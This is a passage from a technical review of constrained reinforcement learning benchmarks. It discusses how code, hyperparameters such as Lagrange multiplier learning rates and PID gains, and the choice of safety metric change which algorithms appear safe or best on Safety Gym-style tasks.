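FOCOPS, the algorithm from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, has the same problem as CPO. Ji and colleagues also compared two programs for it, the SafePO version and the original code. With Car on the first level of Button, the SafePO version earned 4% of PPO's reward, and its cost was 1.21 times the limit. The original code earned 53%, and its cost was 6.02 times the limit, or about 150 units per episode. Each program met the limit on six of the ten tasks, but not the same six. The SafePO version passed with Car on Goal and failed with Swimmer, while the original code did the reverse.

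Ji and colleagues ran this comparison to show that SafePO works, and they conclude that it performs at least as well as the other programs. They followed the original papers strictly and checked their code line by line against well-known open-source versions. But a library's developers know best how to get good results from it, and they have an interest in its doing well. Their summary score also favours SafePO's cautious policies. They divide average reward by average cost, which gives 0.56 for CPO in SafePO, 0.27 in Safety Starter Agents and 0.17 in RL-Safety-Algorithms. This score keeps improving as cost falls below the limit, although the stated problem only requires cost to stay within it. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the programs differ than that SafePO is the best of them.

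These costs are multiples of the limit, so they also can't be compared directly with the violation scores of Ray and colleagues, which are relative to PPO's excess over the limit. The two scales can rank results differently. With Safety Starter Agents, CPO's cost for Car was 3.65 times the limit on Button and 2.49 times on Goal, so Button looks worse. But PPO's cost was 16.09 times the limit on Button and 2.38 times on Goal. On Ray and colleagues' scale, CPO's violation would therefore be 0.18 (2.65/15.09) on Button and 1.08 (1.49/1.38) on Goal, so Goal looks worse.

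### Which details make the difference

Researchers had already seen this problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. Henderson and colleagues found in 2017 that results could vary strongly with hyperparameters and between open-source programs, but they did not trace which details of the programs were responsible, according to *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2020). Rao and colleagues tested several such details separately, with ten runs each on six simulated control tasks. Rescaling the sensor readings to a standard range helped TRPO, the algorithm that CPO builds on, but harmed another algorithm, TD3. The random starting values of the network also affected the results, and two popular OpenAI codebases used different schemes for them by default. On some tasks, PPO learned nothing without rescaled advantages and a learning rate that falls during training,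 two additions that papers rarely emphasise.

These experiments had no cost limit, so they cannot explain CPO's violations. They do show the method that would explain them, which is to change one detail at a time. The main tests of CPO changed many at once:

| | Achiam and colleagues | Ray and colleagues | Gronauer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shaping | Yes, except Point-Gather | No | No |
| Steps per update | 50,000 or 100,000 | 30,000 or 60,000 | 32,000 or 64,000 |
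| Full-length episodes per update | 50 to 3,300 | 30 or 60 | 64 or 128 |
| Units in the two hidden layers | 64 and 32 | 256 and 256 | 64 and 64 |

Achiam and colleagues tested cost shaping directly by running CPO with and without it, and found that shaping reduced overshoot on their tasks. Their test doesn't show that omitting shaping caused the large violations in Safety Gym, and Gronauer's results show that CPO can often meet a limit without it.

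Batch size is a plausible cause that none of the three papers tested separately. CPO decides how much to reduce cost from its estimate of the current cost, and in Safety Gym with Point or Car this estimate came from 30 episodes. For the erratic car described earlier, with all its unsafe steps in one episode out of ten, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 14. The estimate would often put such a car well within a limit of 25 when it was not, or the reverse. But Doggo had 60 episodes per update and the worst violations, so batch size cannot explain everything.

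Gronauer's updates were also smaller. For CPO, he tried values of δ from 0.0001 to 0.001, whereas Achiam and colleagues used 0.01. Because the maximum step length grows with the square root of δ, even his largest steps were less than a third as long as theirs. Shorter steps make the linear model more accurate, which might help CPO meet the limit.

There is better evidence that the way CPO estimates advantages affects its safety. Programs commonly blend the rewards or costs the agent received with a neural network's predictions, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls the blend. At 1, the estimate uses all the rewards or costs received up to the end of the episode. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 for the cost advantages. With the two more complex robots, a value of 1 made the program greatly overestimate the cost gradient and take unsafe steps, while 0.92 worked nearly as well as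 0.5.

*SB-TRPO* describes a similar test on its own algorithm. Replacing estimates from complete episodes with blended ones lowered the probability of safe behaviour from 0.66 to 0.40 with Car on Goal, while the reward measure rose from 1.4 to 5.9. Increasing a separate setting that favours safety brought the probability back up to 0.62 and the reward down to 2.3. The complete-episode estimates were therefore safer in this algorithm, whereas in CPO they led to unsafe steps. The choice of estimator affects safety, but an engineer cannot assume that the safer estimator in one algorithm will be safer in another.

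Normalisation, which rescales advantages to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, may help explain the different verdicts. Rao and colleagues found it in all four codebases they examined. Normalising reward advantages is harmless in CPO, because doubling g leaves the best x unchanged. But rescaling b changes the constraint c + bᵀx ≤ 0. If normalisation made b ten times smaller in the two-parameter example, CPO would calculate that a step that adds 5 to the cost adds only 0.5. An implementer who copies normalisation from a reward-only program and applies it to cost could therefore make CPO unsafe without any visible error.

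*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) raises another objection to normalisation. Programs usually rescale the advantages from all time steps together. The variance at step t is then σₜ²/σ², where σₜ is the standard deviation of the remaining return at that step and σ is the standard deviation over all steps. Little return remains to vary near the end of an episode, so this ratio falls below 1 and the learning signal weakens where, according to the paper, the constraint matters most. It proposes rescaling each time step separately. The argument is sound where returns shrink in this way, but it concerns a different algorithm and doesn't show that normalisation caused any of CPO's violations.

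The simulator may have contributed to the contrast between the results on Safety Gym, which uses MuJoCo, and Bullet-Safety-Gym, which uses PyBullet. It cannot explain the different results on Walker2d, because Ji and colleagues ran all three programs on the same task. The remaining possible causes are the code, the settings and chance. To separate them, someone could take the SafePO version of CPO, replace one component or setting at a time with its counterpart from Safety Starter Agents, and run each variant with enough seeds to see which change raises the cost from 20 to 46.

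## Lagrangian methods and how tuning changes the ranking

Even when all the algorithms come from the same library, their ranking depends on their settings. Lagrangian methods are a good example because a few numbers control how they behave.

### How the multiplier works

A Lagrangian method charges the agent for cost, which turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one. It trains the policy to maximise

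Jᵣ − λ (J꜀ − d)

where λ is the multiplier and Jᵣ, J꜀ and d are the return, cost and limit as before. With λ = 2, avoiding an unsafe step is worthwhile if it loses less than two units of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". After each batch of episodes, the program adjusts this price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J꜀ − d))

The learning rate, η, controls how quickly λ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

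Under certain assumptions, this procedure converges to the best policy that stays within the limit, but the proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the policy may therefore exceed the limit many times before λ is large enough to prevent it.

### Four updates by hand

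Suppose the car has a cost of 35 and a limit of 25, and each policy update changes the cost by 10 × (1 − λ). When λ is 0, the update optimizes only reward and the cost rises by 10. When λ is 1, the cost does not change, and when λ is 2, it falls by 10. The program updates λ first and then the policy.

If λ starts at 0 and η is 0.05, the first four updates set λ to 0.5, 1.25, 1.88 and 2.06. The second row of the table shows the resulting costs, and the other rows show results for different settings.

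| Learning rate | Starting λ | Cost after update 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 44 | 51.1 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 40 | 37.5 | 28.8 | 18.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 30 | 22.5 | 16.3 | 14.4 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

In the second row, the cost rises at first even though the car is already over the limit, because λ is still below 1. By the fourth update the cost is comfortably under the limit, but λ is at its highest, so the cost keeps falling to 10.8 and the car loses reward by being safer than the limit requires. λ then drops to 0, and after eight updates the cost is back over the limit at 27.7.

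A learning rate of 0.01 makes the delay worse, and the cost is still rising after four updates. A rate of 0.2 prevents the long excursion, but λ takes the values 2, 2, 0, 0, so the policy alternates between avoiding hazards and ignoring them. Starting λ at 1 avoids the initial rise, and starting it at 3 brings the cost to zero, perhaps because the car has stopped moving. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that too large an initial λ slows learning.

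This model would oscillate forever, but in real training the shape of the reward and cost functions can damp the swings. Still, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow overshoot on most Safety Gym tasks. With Doggo on the second level of Goal, raising the learning rate made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but very high rates also reduced the return. On a Button task, Stooke and colleagues traced this drop in return to a multiplier that kept jumping between extremes.

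A learning rate that works on one task may fail on another simply because the rewards have a different scale. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right λ ten times larger, and the learning rate has to grow with it. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With Point on Goal, training then went almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

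Units cause similar confusion. Tomilin and colleagues use a learning rate of 3 for PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX, but their update uses the cost per step. In a 1,000-step episode, their rate is equivalent to 0.003 in the units of the example, which is lower than the 0.05 above even though the reported number is 60 times higher.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Control engineers would call the ordinary update integral control, because λ is a running sum of past violations. Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

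λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess, J꜀ − d, and I is the running sum of Δ, which cannot go below zero. The term ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method with K_I as its learning rate.

The proportional term responds to a violation immediately and fades as the violation shrinks. In the example, setting both K_P and K_I to 0.05 gives costs of 35 (the starting value), 35, 30, 25 and 22.5. The cost never falls below 22.5, and after eight updates it is 25.6. The derivative term can act before any violation occurs. If the cost rises from 10 to 20, the derivative term adds 10 × K_D to λ even though the car is still within its limit of 25.

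The proportional term reduced total violations during training at all learning rates below 0.1 on the four Safety Gym tasks that Stooke and colleagues studied most closely. The comparison was fairly even-handed because they ran the ordinary method in the same program over the same range of learning rates. With Doggo on a Button task, the derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the rise in cost towards the limit.

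Later results are mixed. Tomilin and colleagues found that on every easy-level CRAX task where either version exceeded the limit during training, the PID version exceeded it less than the ordinary one. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different method, reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian "even after significant tuning efforts". On a Goal task with the Car robot, the PID version had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the other version.

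Ji and colleagues tested Lagrangian methods on Safety-Gymnasium and call the approach a dependable baseline with limitations. Two of those researchers later co-wrote *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is more critical of the PID version. It reports that both the ordinary and PID versions still oscillate and often violate the limit, and attributes this to sensitivity to settings and to delay. The paper proposes another controller and claims that it cuts violations by up to 74%, but this is a best-case figure from researchers promoting their own method.

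Tuning seems to be harder when there are several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tested a PID method on a task with more than one cost, using gains similar to those in the PID-Lagrangian paper. Only a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits.

*CSPO* reduces the delay in another way. While the policy is over the limit, *CSPO* adds a term to λ that grows with the size of the violation. This amounts to proportional control with an adaptive gain, which is smaller where cost responds strongly to changes in the policy, so that the correction does not overshoot.

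### Comparing learned multipliers with the best fixed one

To judge how well an update rule sets λ, we need to know which λ would have worked best. To find out, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The tasks were Circle, Goal, Button and Push with the Point robot, and velocity tasks with four walking or running robots. They used ten seeds for each value and 35 million steps per run. These experiments made up 2,000 of the study's 2,480 runs.

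Each value of λ gives an average return and an average cost over the last 5% of training. Plotted together, these points trace a frontier, roughly the best return available at each level of cost. A slightly stricter limit reduces return a lot where the frontier is steep, but very little where it is flat. The frontiers differed in shape between tasks, and their slopes also changed within a task, so a limit of 25 may be demanding on one task and easy on another.

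The best multiplier λ depended heavily on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest tested λ up to which the average return stays above 75% of the return with no penalty. This was 1 in the simple DarkRoom task, 10 with Car on Goal, and 30 with Point on Goal.

Spoor and colleagues then compared the best fixed λ for each limit with λ learned by the ordinary update and by the PID version. The table shows their results on the navigation tasks, with the return first and the cost second.

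| Task | Limit | Best fixed λ | Ordinary update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4, 3.9 | 42.4, 9.6 | 41.3, 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 0.3, 11.4 | 0.5, 7.8 | 3.8, 15.6 |
| Button | 25 | 3.8, 14.1 | 5.6, 26.7 | 5.4, 24.9 |
| Push | 10 | 0.9, 11.9 | 0.6, 8.9 | 2.0, 10.7 |
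| Push | 25 | 5.0, 28.1 | 4.4, 25.4 | 5.5, 20.4 |

With a limit of 10, the ordinary update has the best return within the limit on Goal, Button and Push. With a limit of 25, the PID version is best on Circle, Button and Push, and all three methods exceed the limit on Goal. A researcher who tested only one limit could therefore have recommended either method, depending on the limit chosen. Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither update rule is consistently best and that benchmarks should test several limits.

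Some of these results are uncertain. On Push, the ordinary update exceeds the cost limit of 25 by only 0.35, while the standard error of that cost over ten seeds is about 0.75. With a limit of 10, the winning returns on Button and Push are below 1, so even the best policy is of little use. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the ordinary method's return on Goal by about 70% but made no real difference on Circle.

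The best fixed multiplier exceeded the limit in four of the eight rows, even though each task's sweep used 250 training runs. The learned multipliers did about as well. The ordinary update exceeded the limit in three rows and PID in four. Learned multipliers need no sweep over λ, but someone still has to choose their learning rates or gains.

The choice of gains also makes this a weak test of PID control. Spoor and colleagues set both K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, which removed the derivative term. Stooke and colleagues used K_P values of 0.25 and 1 in their main experiments, thousands of times larger. The two programs may scale costs and rewards differently, but the PID version might well have performed differently with other gains.

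### A general setting that changed the ranking

The setting that most affects a comparison may be unrelated to safety. Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time for four algorithms on three easy-level CRAX tasks, with three seeds each. One of these settings was PPO's clip, ε. PPO calculates the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once this ratio has moved more than ε away from 1 in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further brings no additional gain. A smaller ε therefore makes the updates more cautious.

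Their default was 0.3. On Point Push, lowering it to 0.1 had a dramatic effect:

| Algorithm | Reward, cost with ε = 0.3 | Reward, cost with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3, 24.6 | 81.2, 24.9 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 31.4, 25.2 | 81.4, 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0, 25.3 | 82.1, 25.9 |

P3O raises a penalty step by step while the policy exceeds the cost limit. FOCOPS, which has no clip, earned a reward of 50.3 at a cost of 24.2. That reward was higher than those of all three clipped algorithms at the default clip setting, but lower than all three at a clip of 0.1. Of the three, only PPO-Lagrangian overtook FOCOPS while staying within the cost limit of 25, as the other two slightly exceeded that limit.

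PPO-Lagrangian's gain of 56 from the change in ε is unlikely to be due to chance. FOCOPS's scores differed substantially between two experiments with identical settings and 500 million training steps, but only by 11.5. It earned 52.8 in a three-seed sweep and 64.3 in the main ten-seed experiment.

Safety-specific settings affected reward less than the clip did. With multiplier learning rates of 3, 10 and 30, PPO-Lagrangian earned rewards of 32.1, 39.4 and 23.7 on Point Push. Across the Lagrangian methods, P3O and FOCOPS, no safety-specific setting changed the reward by more than a factor of about 2.5. Changing the clip more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward, so tuning only the multiplier would have missed most of the available improvement.

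FOCOPS also improved when its KL coefficient, which controls how strongly it penalizes changes to the policy, was lowered from the default of 1.5 to 0.5. Its reward on Point Push rose from 52.8 to 71.2, closer to the roughly 81 of the other algorithms. The sweep changed only one setting at a time, so it doesn't establish which algorithm is best when each has its best settings. But the main CRAX ranking used a clip of 0.3 throughout, so it understates what the PPO-based methods can do, at least on Point Push.

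Costs varied much less than rewards on the two Point tasks, which is reassuring for anyone who tunes for reward. This pattern does not hold for every benchmark. Gronauer found that no single combination of settings met the cost limits well on all 16 Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks.

### What a fair comparison needs

A new algorithm can beat the baselines through tuning alone if a researcher tunes it carefully but runs them at default settings. On Point Push, a careless researcher could have presented a smaller clip as a new algorithm and reported a threefold improvement over PPO-Lagrangian.

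Tuning can make one algorithm look better than another even when no setting makes any real difference. Suppose a new algorithm and a baseline are equally good at every setting, and a researcher tries nine settings of the new one and one of the baseline. Each of the ten scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the new algorithm wins nine times out of ten. Rerunning the chosen settings with fresh seeds removes this advantage, but when settings do matter, the new algorithm still benefits from having been tuned more than the baseline.

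Giving every algorithm the same tuning budget is only a partial remedy, because equal numbers of trials do not make the searches equally thorough. Nine trials can cover nine learning rates for the ordinary Lagrangian method, but only a small part of the combinations of three PID gains. Gronauer came close to equal budgets by running a grid search for each algorithm. In that comparison, TRPO-Lagrangian, the simple baseline, beat the other three constrained algorithms on ten of the 16 tasks.

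Giving every algorithm the same settings is not a fair substitute for tuning each one. Tomilin and colleagues took their shared PPO settings from Brax, an earlier simulation package whose developers had tuned them for walking and running without constraints. All the PPO-based algorithms used a clip of 0.3, which limited their performance on Point Push but did not affect FOCOPS.

Researchers must also choose whether to tune once or separately for each task. Gronauer chose the best settings for each task, so his scores estimate what an engineer could achieve after a similar search. Tomilin and colleagues used one configuration per algorithm in their main experiments, which is closer to what an engineer would get without a search. Both approaches are useful, but researchers should not compare a new algorithm tuned for each task with a baseline that used the same configuration for every task.

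Reporting the whole sweep helps readers more than reporting only the winning settings. Stooke and colleagues plotted violations against the learning rate, which shows how wide a range of values works. An engineer may prefer an algorithm that does fairly well over a wide range to one that excels at a single value. The rule for choosing a setting also matters. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* lists every multiplier it tried and used a fixed rule on training tasks to choose the one with the fewest violations among those whose return was not clearly worse than with no penalty. A fixed rule leaves less room to pick the setting that most favors the new method.

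A more basic objection is that tuning an algorithm for safety requires unsafe trials. A car that stays exactly at a limit of 25 throughout 10 million training steps spends 250,000 of them in hazards. A search over nine settings with four runs each, like Gronauer's for CPO, would raise this to 9 million, and many of the settings would do worse. The cost rate that Ray and colleagues introduced covers a single training run, so it does not count the hazards from earlier tuning runs.

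Gronauer ignored violations during training because he was considering policies that finish learning in simulation before they are used on a robot. The objection is more serious for algorithms meant to learn safely on the robot itself. A fair comparison of those algorithms would either count the unsafe steps across the entire tuning search or fix the settings in simulation beforehand and test whether they still work on the robot.

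## How the choice of measure decides what counts as safe

Two researchers can run the same program with the same settings, get the same policy, and still disagree about whether it is safe, because they summarise its costs differently.

### Two policies with the same average cost

Suppose policy A, like the steady car described earlier, has 20 unsafe steps in every episode, while policy B, like the erratic car, has none in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth. Both average 20 unsafe steps per episode, which is below the cost limit of 25.

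| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| Episodes over the limit | 0% | 10% | A |
| Mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 20 | 200 | A |
| Episodes with no unsafe step | 0% | 90% | B |

Both policies pass on mean cost, but B fails a limit of 25 on the worst tenth of episodes. B also fails if only 5% of episodes may exceed the limit, but passes if 10% may. The last row reverses the order. If a single unsafe step could kill someone, B is clearly the better policy, because every episode with A contains 20 unsafe steps.

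The result also depends on the limit. If the limit falls from 25 to 15, both policies fail on mean cost, but A now exceeds the limit in every episode and B in only one out of ten, so B also does better in the second row.

The standard formula can favour policies like B. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that an optimal policy for a CMDP may combine rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent excessive caution. Suppose a robot can drive cautiously, with a return of 10 and a cost of 0, or recklessly, with a return of 30 and a cost of 200. If the limit on average cost is 25, a perfect CMDP algorithm with only these two options would drive recklessly in one episode out of eight. The average cost would then be exactly 25, and the average return would be 12.5, compared with 10 for always driving cautiously.

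B's failure in the tenth episode might be due to the layout rather than bad luck. Suppose B fails whenever the layout has a narrow gap, which happens in one layout out of ten. In a warehouse full of narrow gaps, it would then have 200 unsafe steps in almost every episode. Tomilin and colleagues' constraint would exclude such a policy, because it requires expected cost to stay within the limit from every starting state. But their test averages the cost over 128 episodes, so B could pass it.

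### Published results with the same problem

Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained five variants of one algorithm with the Car robot on the first level of Goal, using a cost limit of 25. Three variants constrain the mean cost. The other two, UCP and UCP-NR, constrain only the part of each episode's cost that exceeds the limit. Each result comes from five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Variant | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
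|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP-NR-Mean | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| UCP-NA | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| UCP-Mean | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP-NR | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

All five policies have a mean cost below the limit of 25, so a benchmark that picks the highest return among the safe policies would choose UCP-NR-Mean, which exceeds the limit in about a third of its episodes. The benchmark would choose UCP if at most 10% of episodes were allowed to exceed the limit, and UCP-NR if at most 5% were.

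Methods can also rank differently by how often they exceed the limit than by how far they exceed it. UCP-Mean exceeds the limit more often than UCP-NR-Mean, but by less. Its excess averaged over all episodes is 0.364 × (46.0 − 25), or about 7.6, compared with 9.3 for UCP-NR-Mean.

*SB-TRPO* reports both mean cost and the share of episodes with no violation, which it calls the safety probability. TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 6.3 on both the Push task with the Car robot and the velocity task with the Swimmer robot, but 89% of episodes had no violation on Push, compared with 33% on Swimmer. Dividing the mean cost by the share of unsafe episodes gives an average cost per unsafe episode of about 57 on Push and 9 on Swimmer. The algorithm therefore behaved rather like policy B on Push and was closer to policy A on Swimmer.

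The Swimmer figure of 33% is an average over training runs. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.42, close to the maximum possible for a share with that average. Some runs must have produced policies that were safe in nearly every episode, and others policies that were hardly ever safe. The average may therefore not describe any single policy that an engineer could install on a robot.

Averaging over tasks hides failures as well. PCPO, an algorithm that alternates between improving reward and moving the policy back towards the constraint, had these mean costs on the seven tasks in *SB-TRPO*:

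| Car Circle | Point Push | Car Push | Point Goal | Car Goal | Hopper velocity | Swimmer velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 14 | 17 | 18 | 17 | 3.9 | 73 |

PCPO's average cost across the tasks is 21, which would pass under the customary limit of 25, although its cost on Swimmer is nearly three times that limit. A summary table that showed only the average would omit this worst result. The experiments aimed at a limit of zero, so PCPO failed on every task by the paper's own standard.

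Finally, a total can combine different kinds of accident. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a version of their algorithm with a separate limit for each kind of cost, and tested it with Car on the second level of Goal. When they relaxed only the limit on hazards, the total cost was 7.4, mostly from driving through hazards. When they relaxed only the limit on setting vases in motion, the total was 7.5, mostly from the vases. The second policy also had a higher return, 6.6 against 2.4. If the hazards represent people and the vases represent crockery, the nearly equal totals are little help in judging which policy is safer.

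### What different protocols score

Evaluation protocols across the field differ in similar ways. For example, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports an "episode constraint violation rate" instead of mean cost.

| Protocol | Behaviour that it scores | Main safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | End of training, plus all training steps | Mean cost above the limit of 25; cost rate |
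| Gronauer | Final policy without action noise, best settings from a grid | Mean cost against the limit |
| Ji and colleagues | Trained policy | Mean cost as a multiple of the limit of 25 |
| Tomilin and colleagues | Final policy, 128 test episodes | Whether mean cost is below 25 |
| Moghimi and Ávila Pires | Trained policy, 1,000 test episodes per seed | Whether mean cost is below 25 |
| *SB-TRPO* | Last 50 training episodes | Share of episodes with no violation |
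| Hao and colleagues | Last 10% of training iterations | Episode violation rate |
| *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* | Each third of training | Longest run of unsafe steps |

Measures with the same name can count different things. An episode violation rate could be the share of episodes over a cost limit, or the share with any violation at all. For policy A, with a limit of 25, the first is 0% and the second is 100%. In the experiments of Hao and colleagues, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had violation rates between 46% and 51% with Point and Car on Goal. If the rate counts episodes over a limit, this is roughly what one would expect, because these algorithms steer the average cost towards the limit and many episodes fall on either side of it. If it counts episodes with any violation, about half the episodes were entirely safe.

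The second column of the table matters as much as the third. Scores from the end of training include exploration noise, which Gronauer switched off for his final test. The fair choice is the score that matches how the robot will run after training.

The number of test episodes limits what a protocol can detect. If a policy has a 1% chance of catastrophe in each episode, the chance that 128 test episodes include none is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. With 1,000 episodes, that chance is negligible. Measures of the worst cases need more episodes than the mean does, because the worst tenth of 128 episodes is only about 13.

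Moghimi and Ávila Pires's algorithm accepts a new cost limit after training, so they tested several limits. For each velocity task, they reported the limit with the best return among those that kept the mean cost below 25 with 95% confidence. This test is stricter than checking only whether the mean is below 25. However, choosing among limits gave their algorithm a selection step that the rival algorithms did not have, although Moghimi and Ávila Pires argue that users would adjust the limit in the same way.

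### What each definition of safety rules out

Limiting expected total cost does restrict bad episodes, but only weakly. Costs cannot be negative, so by Markov's inequality

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k

where C is the cost of an episode and k is any positive number. With an average of at most 25, no more than one episode in ten can cost 250 or more. Conversely, a designer who wanted to use this inequality to ensure that at most 5% of episodes reach a cost of 25 would have to set the limit on the mean at 1.25.

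An average limit also lets the algorithm incur some cost in every episode. *SB-TRPO* reports that when the cost limit rose from 0 to 15, the share of episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1% for CPO with Swimmer, and from 81% to 44% for TRPO-Lagrangian with Car on Circle. With a limit of 15, a policy can therefore satisfy the CMDP while almost never completing an episode safely.

#### Limits on the bad episodes

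The probabilistic constraint described earlier, also called a chance constraint, can be written as:

P(C > d) ≤ α

The designer must now choose two numbers, d and α, and either choice can change which algorithm wins. On the Goal task with the four-legged Doggo robot, Hao and colleagues report a return of 25.7 and a violation rate of 4.8% for CPO, against 25.1 and 0.3% for their own algorithm. CPO therefore wins if the designer accepts a violation rate of 5%, but loses if the limit is 1%.

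A chance constraint ignores the size of a violation. If B's bad episodes cost 26 instead of 200, its score would stay at 10%. A tail-risk constraint, such as a limit on the worst tenth of episodes, takes size into account. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For policy B, whose bad episodes make up a tenth of the total, it is

CVaR = 20 / α  for α between 0.1 and 1

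The worst tenth of B's episodes average 200, the worst half average 40, and all of them together average 20. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* reports the average over the worst half, and by that measure B would fail a limit of 25. B would pass only if the "worst" episodes included at least 80% of all episodes. A paper that claims to control tail risk therefore also has to state what fraction of episodes it counts as the tail.

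Moghimi and Ávila Pires use the average excess over the limit, E[max(0, C − d)], which is 0 for policy A and 17.5 for policy B. Requiring an average excess of exactly zero would forbid every episode over the limit, so their algorithm allows a small tolerance.

The standard deviation of the costs is 0 for A and 60 for B, so B is less predictable. But a policy that spends 200 steps in hazards in every episode also has a standard deviation of 0, so a low spread doesn't show that a policy is safe. An engineer can use the spread to judge how far to trust the average, much as Flageat and colleagues argued for returns.

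#### Limits at every step

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a limit on total cost over an episode suits harms such as energy consumption or overuse of a resource, but that avoiding accidents requires a constraint at every step. The simplest such constraint limits the expected cost of each step to a small number, ε.

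If the expected cost of every step is at most ε = (1 − γ)d, where γ is the discount factor, then the expected discounted total is at most d. A policy can stay within that total and still exceed the per-step limit by concentrating its cost in a few steps, so the per-step constraint is stricter. How strict it is depends on ε. With γ = 0.99 and d = 25, ε is 0.25, so if an unsafe step has a cost of 1, each step could still have a 25% chance of being unsafe.

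Checking the cost one step at a time can also reveal danger too late to avoid it. Hao and colleagues use the example of a car approaching an obstacle. Suppose the car is 8 metres away, is travelling at 10 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its current cost is 0 because it has not hit anything. But it needs 10 metres to stop, so no action can now prevent a crash that earlier braking could have avoided.

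Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the expected discounted cost of the future at every state that the agent visits:

Q꜀(s, a) ≤ δ

Here Q꜀ is the future cost after taking action a in state s. The experiments set δ = 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen k steps ahead adds 0.99ᵏ to Q꜀, which stays above 0.1 for k up to 229. The constraint therefore forbids any action that makes a collision certain within 229 steps, so the car would have to brake in time.

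Both policies in the first example fail this test because each reaches states from which an unsafe step is certain. The test still averages over what might happen next, so it allows some risk. For example, a 10% chance of a collision on the next step, with no other risk, gives a Q꜀ of exactly 0.1 and is allowed. "Safe at every step" in this sense means that the risk is limited at every step, but an accident is still possible.

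*SB-TRPO* sets the strictest standard, that no episode should contain any violation. It distinguishes soft constraints, such as wear and tear, from hard ones, such as collisions with people, and argues that even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable. It therefore reports safety probability, the share of episodes without a violation. None of the 11 algorithms it compares reached near-perfect safety on the harder tasks, so the score there shows how far each fell short.

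*SB-TRPO* reports a "safe reward", which averages the return over all episodes but counts the return of any unsafe episode as 0. This combines success and safety in one number and works well when returns are positive, but replacing a negative return with 0 raises the score of an unsafe episode. For example, PPO-Lagrangian had an average reward of −0.47 but a safe reward of −0.29 with the Point robot on the Push task. *SB-TRPO* partly avoids the problem by ignoring methods with a negative safe reward when it picks the safest method.

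#### Limits on unbroken runs

None of these scores distinguishes a robot that clips the edges of 20 hazards from one that sits in a single hazard for 20 steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* illustrates this with two paths of similar total cost. In one, the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps is 8, and in the other it is 3. The paper's measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), divides the longest run in each episode by the length of the episode, takes the highest value in each batch of episodes, and averages over batches:

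EMCC = E[ max over episodes of (longest unsafe run / episode length) ]

If both paths last 50 steps, their scores are 0.16 and 0.06. The paper computes the measure separately for the first, middle and last third of training, so that good behaviour later cannot hide long violations at the start.

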